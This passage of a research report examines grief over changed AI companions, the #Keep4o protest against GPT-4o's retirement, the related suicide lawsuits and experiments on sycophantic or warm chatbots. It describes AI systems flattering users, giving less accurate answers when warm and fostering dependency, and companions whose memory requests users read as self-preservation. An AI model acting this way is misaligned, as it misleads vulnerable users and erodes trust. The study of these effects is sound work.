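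The number of flagged posts does not reliably show how many people had lost a companion. In a test on 500 posts, the researchers found 50 about discontinuation, while the model flagged 68 and was wrong about 27 of them. It then flagged 28% of the full collection, about twice the rate in the test. Five in six flagged posts came from the Character.AI community. The framework is based on the posts that people read, and the paper doesn't give the share that fell into each pattern.

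The researchers found that many users think of the companion as separate from the model and the company that run it. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," another companion app. Others tried to move a companion's "essence" to a new service by copying chat logs, character descriptions and saved memories. Some also distinguished the companion from the ordinary chatbot that produced its messages, and complained of "the bot slipping my ai partners out of character".

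The AI's own replies can encourage users to believe that a separate individual is at risk. One user discussed "upgrading her memory" with an AI friend and concluded that the upgrade was "something she deeply wants for her own sake". In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, some participants saw self-preservation in a companion's request that they write "memory documents" about the relationship. Such requests are weak evidence for this belief, since a model can produce them simply because the conversation has turned to memory and loss, but they may sound to the user like the companion's own account of what is happening.

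Users make three judgements about a change in their AI companion: how human the companion is, whether the loss is final, and where the cause of the change lies (the *locus of change*). Poonsiriwong and colleagues inferred the first from language such as "she", a personal name or "my partner". They found seven recurring combinations of these judgements.

| Pattern | What the user thinks has happened | How human the AI seems | Can it be undone? | Locus of change |
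|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible loss | The companion has been lobotomised, possessed or temporarily killed | Strongly | Yes | Company |
| Irreversible loss | The companion has died for good | Strongly | No | AI |
| Technical disruption | The product has a glitch, or a character is behaving oddly | Mildly | Yes | Company or AI |
| Forced breakup | The companion ended things under the company's control | Strongly | Yes | Company |
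| Breakup by the AI | The companion chose to end things | Strongly | Unclear | AI |
| Ending by an attached user | The user ended the relationship | Strongly | Unclear | User |
| Ending by a less attached user | The user stopped using a service | Mildly | Unclear | User |

Users who wrote about the companion as a person tended to describe heartbreak and grief. Those who wrote about it as a tool tended to be annoyed, and they rarely called the loss permanent, presumably because they could replace it. The researchers also looked for exceptions, such as people who used detached language but were still distraught, to find the limits of the pattern.

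### Why some users try repairs and others mourn

Users who blame the company usually believe that the companion is still there. In the posts, they describe companions "trapped behind the Safety Layer", or chats that keep "rerouting to the Safety model" when they raise something important. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* had a similar impression after ChatGPT moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, almost as if the company were "silencing" their companions. Because these users think the companion is intact, they try to rescue it. They ask for advice, reload old conversations, look for ways around the restriction and try again when the effect wears off.

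Users can keep trying to restore a companion even after they stop expecting it to work. One person kept feeding archives of letters and adventures into new chats, knowing that the companion "will glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Partial success probably keeps people trying. Butterworth sometimes saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again.

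Users who think the AI itself has changed have no one to rescue, either because its character has altered and the individual they knew no longer exists, or because it has chosen to leave. In the second case, undoing the change would mean overriding the AI's decision, and users who believed it had chosen to leave rarely discussed repairs. Both groups tended to look back on the relationship and mourn it. Users who had ended the relationship themselves also looked back, but they seemed to find it easier to move on because they knew what had happened and why.

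A small minority saw the companion and the model as the same thing. One user had "an entire AI family" in GPT-4o and reasoned that GPT-5 would inherit the family's memories without being "the same beings", because each model is a different neural network. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that such users accept the loss much as those who blame the AI do. But they don't necessarily accept it while the model could still come back. For example, the user who wrote that Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o was posting under the hashtag of a campaign to keep the model.

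Users can also blame the company while believing that the companion has changed. McCarroll blamed the company for the "lobotomy" and still thought that the person he knew was gone. In one of the paper's own examples of blaming the company, a user says that a Claude upgrade "destroyed" a companion and also "possessed her", though possession would leave her intact but silenced. Who caused the change and whether the companion survived it are separate questions, but the idea of a locus of change combines them. The answer to the second may better predict whether a user attempts repairs.

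A developer also can't sort users by the words they choose. Some people who wrote of a companion's death later described "reincarnating" it on another service. Some users said "lobotomised" to mean permanent damage, while others meant something a company could reverse.

Users who hope to get their old companion back are sometimes right. In February 2023, a Replika user who kept trying to recover the old companion may have looked unable to accept a loss, but the company restored the old version for existing users seven weeks after the Italian order.

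### Does the explanation drive the response?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues write that users' explanations, rather than the events themselves, shaped how people responded. Certain explanations and responses do appear together in the posts, but this could be for several other reasons.

The type of event could explain both how users interpret a change and how they respond to it. In the researchers' summary, the pattern of permanent loss followed a change of model version, whereas the patterns in which users blamed the company also followed new safeguards. A company can lift a safeguard at any time, but a retired model may never return, so users who attempt repairs after a new safeguard and mourn after a version change may just be reading their situations correctly.

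Part of the pattern also comes from how people post. Someone who asks a forum for help with a fix shows that they think the change is reversible, and the researchers relied partly on such requests to judge what users believed. This makes it hard to avoid finding a link between thinking a loss is reversible and trying to repair it. Users who posted about an AI breaking up with them mostly described what had happened and seldom said whether they thought the breakup was final. The researchers also used the wording of the same post to judge both how human the companion seemed and how upset the user was.

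The paper's summary of the seven patterns lists repeated repair attempts as a common response to all of them, including permanent loss, but its main text says that people who saw a loss as final tended towards reflection and acceptance. The main text is more detailed and includes supporting quotations, but the inconsistency makes it harder to know how distinct the patterns are.

People also write for an audience. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, so a member who believes that a companion chose to leave has a reason to explain the change differently there. The posts are mostly in English. Each also captures only one moment, so they can't show whether people blame the company at first and later come to accept a loss.

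*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, describes the same split between repair and acceptance but cites only one source for it. The review also warns that the evidence shows associations, not causes. An experiment could test whether explanations affect behaviour by giving people the same change with different explanations and observing what they do. The De Freitas experiment on coldness didn't do this. Participants were told both that a company update was responsible and that the companion had lost interest, so they could have blamed either.

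### Deletion, departure or death

The closure of Soulmate in September 2023 is a useful comparison because every user faced the same event and knew its cause. Users learned of the closure a few days ahead, so some had time to say goodbye. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, noticed people discussing the shutdown online and obtained ethical approval within about a day. She surveyed 60 people, according to the university.

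As Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise Banks's study, users moved between three accounts of what they had lost, which Banks's title calls deletion, departure and death. They described the end of a piece of technology, the end of a relationship, or the death of someone. A few people were merely disappointed, and others were in deep grief. The event was the same for everyone, so it can't account for these differences, but the users' attachment, circumstances and beliefs all could.

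They could react this way without mistaking the software for a human being. In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, Banks said that the participants understood what a chatbot was and summarised their view as roughly "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". A person can therefore write about a companion's death and still explain accurately, in technical terms, why the service closed.

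Futurism describes two users who made opposite choices about rebuilding their companions. Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate it elsewhere. It told her not to, and she held a farewell ritual she had devised the day before the closure. Mike Hepp asked his companion, Sam, a series of questions and used the answers to build an imitation in Kindroid. He gave the new Sam a backstory in which the developers' offices had been destroyed, and described him as "a ghost in the machine".

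### One filter, four explanations

Suppose a companion app adds a safety filter. When the model produces a romantic reply, the filter replaces it with a fixed sentence suggesting another subject. The company doesn't change the model, the stored memories or the character's instructions. Four users notice the new sentence. The framework suggests how each would understand it and what each might tell the developer.

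The first user blames the company. This user believes that the companion, Nora, is still there and wants to answer, and writes to the developer, "Your filter won't let Nora talk to me. Turn it off." The user is right that the filter caused the change, but the complaint gives the developer little help in judging the filter, because the user would object to any restriction on Nora, whether it blocked harmless affection or something dangerous. This user will probably also try workarounds and may complain again each time one fails, so a single person could account for many reports.

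The second user thinks Nora has changed, and writes, "She's gone cold. She doesn't love me any more." A developer who took this to mean her personality had changed would check the model and the instructions and find no difference. The user may well not complain to the developer at all, since there seems to be nobody left to bring back. The only sign might be a farewell post on a forum or a cancelled subscription, which a developer who counted complaints would miss.

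The third user believes that Nora is the model, takes the colder replies as proof that it was replaced, and writes, "You've swapped the model. Bring back the old one." The model hasn't changed, so the claim is false and, by this user's own standard, Nora has survived. If the developer could show that convincingly, the user would have less reason to mourn and might join the first user in asking the company to remove the filter.

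The fourth user drafts romantic fiction with the app and regards it as a tool. This user writes, "Prompts that worked yesterday now get the same refusal every time. Is anyone else seeing this?", and attaches two examples. This report is the easiest of the four to reproduce. It also makes the change look like a small fault, and if nobody fixes it, the user will find another app.

A developer who sorted these messages by the users' explanations would record a dispute over safety policy, a personality problem, an unauthorised model change and a bug. To discover that all four concern the same filter, the developer would need the exact sentence each user saw and the time it first appeared, which only the fourth user included.

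## What happened when GPT-4o was withdrawn?

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 users protested, and the company brought the model back within days. In February 2026 they protested again, but OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal. By then, several families were suing the company, blaming the model for the deaths of relatives.

### Removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT for most users. Complaints soon filled Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user whose post received 10,000 upvotes. The user called the change "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

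Over the following weekend, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers. He also announced higher limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and a label showing which model was answering. He then wrote on X that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

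Altman had promised only to watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding how long to keep it. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, along with several others, including the original GPT-5. The company said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and liked the model's style and warmth. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since improved at creative work and gained settings for warmth and enthusiasm, so OpenAI considered those needs met. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on improving the models most people used. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't mention the lawsuits or give safety as a reason.

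Campaigners disputed what the 0.1% meant. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), describes a petition which objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically, so they had to switch back to GPT-4o by hand. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. If OpenAI counted them in its total, the share among subscribers who did have the choice was higher, but the company didn't publish it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer, and if 100 million people used it on a given day, 0.1% would be 100,000 people. The figure supports OpenAI's claim that most people had moved on, but it doesn't measure how much the model mattered to those who hadn't.

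OpenAI gave 15 days' notice this time, and people used the time to organise. *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an invite-only Reddit community with thousands of members, r/4oforever, and users who were cancelling their subscriptions. A Change.org petition to keep GPT-4o, started in April 2025, passed 20,000 signatures. OpenAI retired the model on schedule. On February 28, about thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters, with several hundred paper cranes.

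The campaign has since asked for less and less. In August 2025 its supporters wanted GPT-4o back, and that September they wanted OpenAI to stop sending their sensitive messages to another model. From February 2026 some asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that others could run it. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation repeated the request, noting that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings don't address the harm alleged in the lawsuits, which is the effect of long conversations on vulnerable people. If OpenAI wouldn't release the weights, the coalition wanted it to promise publicly not to delete them. By October 11, 2026, the Change.org petition had 23,930 signatures and the February petition for open weights had 472, and 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded.

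After GPT-4o was withdrawn in February, developers could still use it through the API. OpenAI scheduled the oldest API version, from May 2024, for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, from the API on January 14, 2027, and that some of their plugins may depend on GPT-4o mini.

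### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Seven more lawsuits followed on November 6, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to an Associated Press report summarised on the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

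One of the seven lawsuits concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's review of such cases, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. The #Keep4o users also thought that a change of model had done serious harm, but the change they blamed was the loss of GPT-4o.

On January 30, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one court handle the evidence and legal questions that the cases share. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases share the allegation that GPT-4o was a defective product.

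By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) identifies a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that ChatGPT's design was defective because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

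In another case, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI sought dismissal because the family was also suing in state court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to build dependency.

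The litigation now extends beyond GPT-4o. The newest plaintiffs include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to the complaint, Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, six weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, so a later model presumably wrote the replies. None of these allegations has been tried in the coordinated proceeding, but if the Habib complaint is accurate, the danger continued after GPT-4o was withdrawn.

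### Who posted under #Keep4o?

The 1,482 #Keep4o posts in Lai's dataset were written in English between August 6 and 14, 2025, and came from 381 accounts. More than half of these accounts posted only once, while the ten busiest wrote 28% of the posts. Two in five posts were replies, most often to Altman.

Two researchers read every post and applied ten codes, such as "companionship attribution" for treating the AI as a genuine companion. They used these codes to calculate the shares of posts expressing instrumental dependency (13%), relational attachment (27%) and both (6.3%). Nearly six in ten posts received none of the ten codes. The percentages cover only what a small group of protesters wrote over nine days, so they can't be used to estimate what share of GPT-4o's users were attached to it.

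Even within this group, the 13% is a poor measure of how many people were protesting about work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, received the code for productivity. Most of the other posts in the dependency group appear to be there because of a code called "personal relevance", which covers feeling validated, remembered and understood, and doesn't necessarily involve work.

But the ten codes also don't cover the quality of GPT-5's answers, even though Lai describes many posts calling the model less creative, less nuanced and unreliable for complex professional tasks. A user who wrote only that GPT-5 was worse at fiction might not appear in either group. The study therefore gives good examples of both kinds of grievance but doesn't show which was more common.

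Some of the examples are hard to classify. One user didn't care whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". That user may have been mourning a friend or may have found GPT-5 unpleasant to work with. Other users were clearly mourning a companion. One, whose companion was called Hugh, wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye."

### Did losing the choice cause the protest?

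Many users were angry that OpenAI had decided for them. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai proposed that this loss of choice turned private grievances into a campaign about users' rights, and tested the idea by searching the posts for particular words.

The first word list measured how strongly a post described a loss of choice. Phrases such as "without warning" scored 1, "no option" scored 2, and coercive language such as "forced" or "dictated" scored 3. A second list identified *rights-based protest*, using words such as "rights", "democracy" and "user control". A third identified *relational protest*, using words such as "grief", "betrayal" and "soul".

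Of the posts that mentioned any loss of choice, 27.7% also used rights language, compared with 14.9% of the other posts (risk ratio 1.85, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). The table shows how this varied with the strength of the wording.

| Description of lost choice | Posts | With rights language | With relational language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
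| Explicit, such as "no option" (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The jump to 51.6% represents 16 of the 31 coercive posts, and the whole result depends on that group. The published percentages imply that 83 posts mentioned a loss of choice. Of the 52 that weren't coercive, about 13% used rights language, no more than among posts that didn't mention choice. Lai treats the jump as suggestive because the group is small.

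In the abstract, Lai calls the "coercive deprivation of user choice" a key catalyst of the protest, but the test can't establish that. OpenAI took GPT-4o away from most users at the same time and in the same way, and the posts differ only in how users described it. Someone who already thought of model access as a right would likely write that OpenAI had "forced" the change on them. In that case, the political view would explain the coercive language. Everyone in the sample was also already using a protest hashtag, so the study includes no one who lost the model and kept quiet.

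The word lists also cause problems. Lai designed them not to overlap, but the published examples include "removed without consent" in the list for coercion and "consent" in the list for rights, so one phrase might count as both. The choice list also missed most of the relevant posts. When the researchers read the posts, they found a loss of choice in roughly 670, but only about 70 of those matched the list. The comparison group therefore included many people who complained about lost choice in other words. The researchers had judged both choice and rights language by reading, but the main test used the lists.

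Posts by the same person aren't independent either. A few prolific campaigners who often used the word "forced" could have written many of the 16 posts, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that.

Lai also concludes that loss of choice was linked to rights-based protest but not to relational protest. The evidence for that contrast is weak. Relational language was 1.44 times as common in posts that mentioned any loss of choice as in posts that didn't, with a confidence interval of 0.91 to 2.28. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, but it also overlaps heavily with the interval for rights language.

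The idea is plausible because psychologists have found that people often resist a restriction more strongly when it is an obvious threat to their freedom than when it comes about passively, a response they call *reactance*. To test whether reactance explains #Keep4o, a developer could move some randomly chosen users to a new model, let others choose when to switch, and compare the two groups' complaints.

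### Why people protested instead of moving elsewhere

When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users rebuilt their companions on other services. Lai found relatively few #Keep4o posts about doing this, and explains the difference using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *exit*, leaving an organisation you are unhappy with, and *voice*, staying and trying to change it.

To the user whose companion, Rui, could not exist without GPT-4o, a copy in a rival app would have been someone else. Only OpenAI could bring Rui back, so all the user could do was pressure the company. Many people also relied on ChatGPT for work or study, which made it harder to leave.

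Lai calls such companions "platform-bound". Rui's case suggests that the user was attached to the model more than to the platform, since ChatGPT itself remained available. This would also explain why campaigners later asked for GPT-4o's weights, which would let someone run the same model outside OpenAI and, by this user's standard, keep Rui. The API offered a limited way to keep using the model after February 2026. In October one long-standing campaigner was still holding live video conversations with GPT-4o, according to 量子位.

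The lack of posts about moving to another service could also have simpler causes. People who had already left had little reason to post under #Keep4o. The study covers only nine days, and OpenAI announced GPT-4o's return about three days in, which gave subscribers who might have left a reason to stay. One post in the sample suggests that its author was considering a move: "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." In February 2026, when the protest failed, more people talked about leaving. "No 4o — no subscription for me," one Reddit user wrote. These people may have seen GPT-4o as irreplaceable all along and left once OpenAI made clear that it wasn't coming back.

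### Was the backlash emotional or practical?

In an interview on August 8, 2025, Altman at first attributed resistance to GPT-5 to people wanting a "yes man", according to *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025), a short ethnography of the backlash on X, Reddit and the Chinese network Xiaohongshu. He also warned against relying on AI for psychological support. OpenAI had reason to worry about flattery, having withdrawn an overly sycophantic GPT-4o update that April, and it had designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic.

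Many posts support the view that people had become dependent. A Xiaohongshu user wrote that they had cried all day, and others replied that they had lost their appetite or broken down. A #Keep4o user credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression and added, "He's my everything." Platformer discussed the backlash alongside reports of ChatGPT users with delusions, and concluded that people without delusions could also form strong bonds with these models.

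These posts are good evidence of attachment, but they don't show that the attachment was harmful or that it depended on flattery. People also grieve for things that were good for them. Lin argues that the tears showed only that the relationship had become part of someone's emotional life, not whether the attachment was healthy.

Lin, a doctoral student in religious studies at Heidelberg University, also found that GPT-5's supporters often attributed criticism of the model to emotional attachment, which gave people an excuse to ignore other complaints. Many critics said that GPT-5 performed worse, kept track of context less well, or that its release had taken away their choice of model. They posted screenshots comparing the two models' answers, though they picked the examples themselves. On Reddit, some supporters treated coding ability as the measure of progress and described critics as people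 who used GPT "only for conversation rather than real work".

The ethnography appeared a week after GPT-5's launch and contains no counts, so it can't show how common such dismissals were. In explaining the complaints, Lin gives more weight to the relationships people had built over months of daily conversation than to the quality of GPT-4o's answers.

OpenAI's actions are better evidence that many complaints were practical. In August it raised usage limits and promised to show which model was answering. Those changes would help someone who felt nothing for GPT-4o but had run out of messages or suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to a cheaper model. Altman's apology, a few days after the "yes man" remark, was about people's workflows. In January, OpenAI said subscribers had needed more time for uses that included creative work.

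GPT-4o's warmth was part of what made it useful to some people. 量子位 cites a Forbes report that autistic users were especially upset by OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o, which autistic and other neurodivergent people often used to sort through their emotions and work out how to express themselves. A colder model may be a worse tool for these users, which would make "It's gone cold" a practical complaint.

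## Does attachment bias judgements of a model's behaviour?

People who are attached to a model claim that its answers were accurate, that they could trust it, that it had feelings, or that its replacement is worse. Attachment could distort some of these judgements without affecting others.

Experiments show that people rate an AI more highly when it takes their side, and that a month with a warm AI makes them slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. But nearly all of these experiments varied how warm or agreeable the AI was, over periods ranging from a single reply to four weeks. No published study appears to have measured how attached people were to a model and then checked their judgements of it against known answers.

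### Is the reply accurate?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments, involving 2,405 people in the United States, on how people judge advice that flatters them. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sycophantically took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

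The table shows how far the sycophantic replies moved participants' ratings, which were out of seven.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
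| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the imagined disputes, the higher quality ratings look like an error, at least by the forum's standards, because participants preferred the reply that the forum's readers would have rejected. The live conversations are harder to interpret. The researchers looked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, but the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat their actions as unjustified regardless. Participants who rated it lower may have noticed that it was unfair. A neutral chatbot would have been a better comparison, but the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

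Quality is also broader than accuracy, since people may rate a reply highly because it was kind or clearly written. Participants' ratings of who was in the right are closer to a judgement of fact, and those ratings changed more than the quality ratings did.

A warm manner can also come with less accurate answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the share of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points.

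The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the question included a mistaken belief, such as a user's guess that the capital of France is London. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The gap did not change significantly when the user expressed closeness to the model. A warm model may therefore be least reliable for people who are upset, whether or not they are attached to it.

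Three of the models stayed about as accurate as before, or became more accurate, when they were trained on the same conversations in a cold style. This suggests that warmth caused the drop in accuracy. Most of the warm models matched the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

The tests by Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' answers and involved no users, so they don't show whether a fond user would notice the extra mistakes. Participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues rated warm and cold versions equally helpful, but helpfulness ratings don't reveal whether someone would have caught a wrong answer.

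### Is the model trustworthy?

The sycophantic replies raised trust in both the AI's ability and its integrity. In the 2025 preprint of the *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated ability on being dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, and integrity on traits that included being truthful, genuine and considerate.

People who think they behaved well have some reason to see an adviser that agrees with them as more capable, but less reason to see it as more truthful, because an AI that approves of everyone would also agree with them.

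*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 participants on whether people can see this kind of slant. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot affirmed one group's views on gun control, questioned another's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated the test with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and healthcare.

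Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The sample was roughly balanced between Democrats and Republicans, so an argument that matched one participant's view could have contradicted another's. Participants seem to have judged a chatbot's bias partly by how far its position was from their own.

The conversations about personal conflicts produced a different result. Participants often described the AI with words such as "objective" or "fair", and according to the preprint, they did so about as often whether it was sycophantic or disapproving. One study asked for ratings of bias, while the other counted what people wrote in their own words. People may also be quicker to suspect bias when the subject is politics than when it is a quarrel with a relative.

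In the second imagined-dispute experiment, the more objective participants thought the adviser was, the more a sycophantic reply convinced them that they were right and the less willing it made them to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured how close the adviser seemed to the participant, but they single out perceived objectivity as the factor that notably strengthened the effect. If the same is true of long relationships, users who regard a companion as impartial are most at risk, and affection may matter less. This prediction is weakly supported, because the experiment tested only one reply from an unfamiliar adviser.

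In *Digital Companionship* (2025), Replika users reported more trust in AI than ChatGPT users did, with averages of 4.89 and 4.48, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Using a companion may increase trust, but people who already trust AI may also be more willing to try one, so surveys of actual users can't settle whether attachment biases judgement.

### Does the model have a mind?

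Repeated use seems to affect people's judgements about AI consciousness. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how conscious AI seems when people interact with it, and whether it really is conscious, including whether it has emotions, is self-aware and feels pleasure and pain. A month with a warm version raised answers to the first question by 11 points out of 100, and to the second by about five, compared with a cold version. Most participants still believed that AI isn't conscious.

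Among participants who had only one conversation, a warm version raised belief that the AI was really conscious by less than one point, which could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the belief takes repeated contact to form. However, these participants answered a month after the conversation and may have forgotten it, and participants weren't randomly assigned to groups.

The trial doesn't show that attachment caused the belief, either. The warm versions claimed to have feelings and experiences, and participants may simply have believed those claims. Personal conversations and giving the AI access to past chats also each made AI seem about five points more conscious.

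There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so nobody can say which participants were mistaken. But participants were randomly assigned a friendly or formal version of one model, and this changed their views about AI in general. A model's manner is poor evidence about whether AI systems are conscious.

The difference between groups of existing users is larger. In *Digital Companionship*, Replika users attributed about 0.6 standard deviations more personhood to their chatbot than ChatGPT users did. Replika presents itself as a character with a name and a life, so this difference could come from the product, the kind of people who choose it or the bond they form with it.

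### Is the new version worse?

De Freitas cites an analysis of Reddit posts written after Replika removed erotic role-play and after OpenAI launched GPT-5. In both cases, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to want the earlier version back. However, wanting it back doesn't necessarily mean they believed it gave better answers.

People can sometimes separate their attachment to an AI system from their judgement of it. In the earlier experiments on imagined updates, companion users agreed that an upgraded companion was more capable even though it seemed less like the same individual. However, they had read that it was better, so they may not have been judging this for themselves.

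Real users have to judge a model's behaviour for themselves, and research has not established how attachment affects their accuracy. Someone who has used a model for months has more reason to resist a new version but, like the programmers who complained about Claude, also has more experience to help them notice a fault.

### What could cause a bias?

The *halo effect* occurs when a good impression of one quality spreads to others, as when a friendly person also seems clever. Most of the evidence suggests that warmth does not make an AI seem more useful in this way. In the four-week trial, the difference in helpfulness between warm and cold versions was 0.2 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3), so any halo effect there was small. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, whether replies were friendly or machine-like in style had no significant effect on how participants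 rated their quality.

Agreement is a more likely source of bias than warmth, since a single approving reply made an adviser seem both more capable and more honest. But a good overall impression doesn't explain everything. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues compared chatbots that offered facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. People enjoyed the conversations because of the validation, but became more certain and more extreme because of the one-sided facts. If liking the chatbot had persuaded them, validation should also have made them more certain and more extreme.

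Attached users may also engage in *motivated reasoning*, reaching a conclusion because they want it to be true. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that believing a chatbot is conscious can bring psychological and social benefits, which gives people a strong motive to believe it. The paper cites evidence that companions relieve loneliness and help people cope with grief, but acknowledges that people may get such benefits without the belief, which would weaken the motive. The argument offers a reason people might deceive themselves, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

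A user can also end up badly wrong without being motivated to reach a particular conclusion. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model of an "Ideal Bayesian", a hypothetical person who updates their beliefs perfectly in response to evidence. When a sycophantic chatbot affirms this person's hunch, they become more confident and propose a bolder version, which the chatbot affirms too. As this repeats, even a perfect reasoner can become convinced of something false. A devoted user who overrates an idea, or the AI that praised it, may therefore be reasoning normally from bad evidence. In that case, changing the AI's replies would help more than warning the user about attachment.

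The effort people put into a persona could have a similar effect. Consumer researchers have found that people overvalue things they helped to make (the IKEA effect), and someone who has spent months correcting a companion's style has helped to make it. None of the experiments on sycophancy or warmth used an AI that participants had shaped themselves, so this explanation rests on analogy. A preference for a familiar model is also not always a bias, because prompts refined for one model may work better with it.

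Some evidence suggests that familiarity affects how people judge an AI. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 110 users of AI companions as they talked to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. How people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot. Their impressions of the two differed at first but began to converge in the third week.

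An unfamiliar model may therefore seem worse partly because it is unfamiliar, and people who judge it in its first few days may later change their minds. The #Keep4o posts that Lai studied all came from the days around GPT-5's launch. However, the participants in Hwang and colleagues' study still had their own companions, so they weren't judging a replacement for one they had lost. The convergence may also just reflect how each person tends to see any chatbot. Familiarity doesn't always make people like a chatbot more, either. In the four-week trial, people came to like the cold versions more and the warm versions less.

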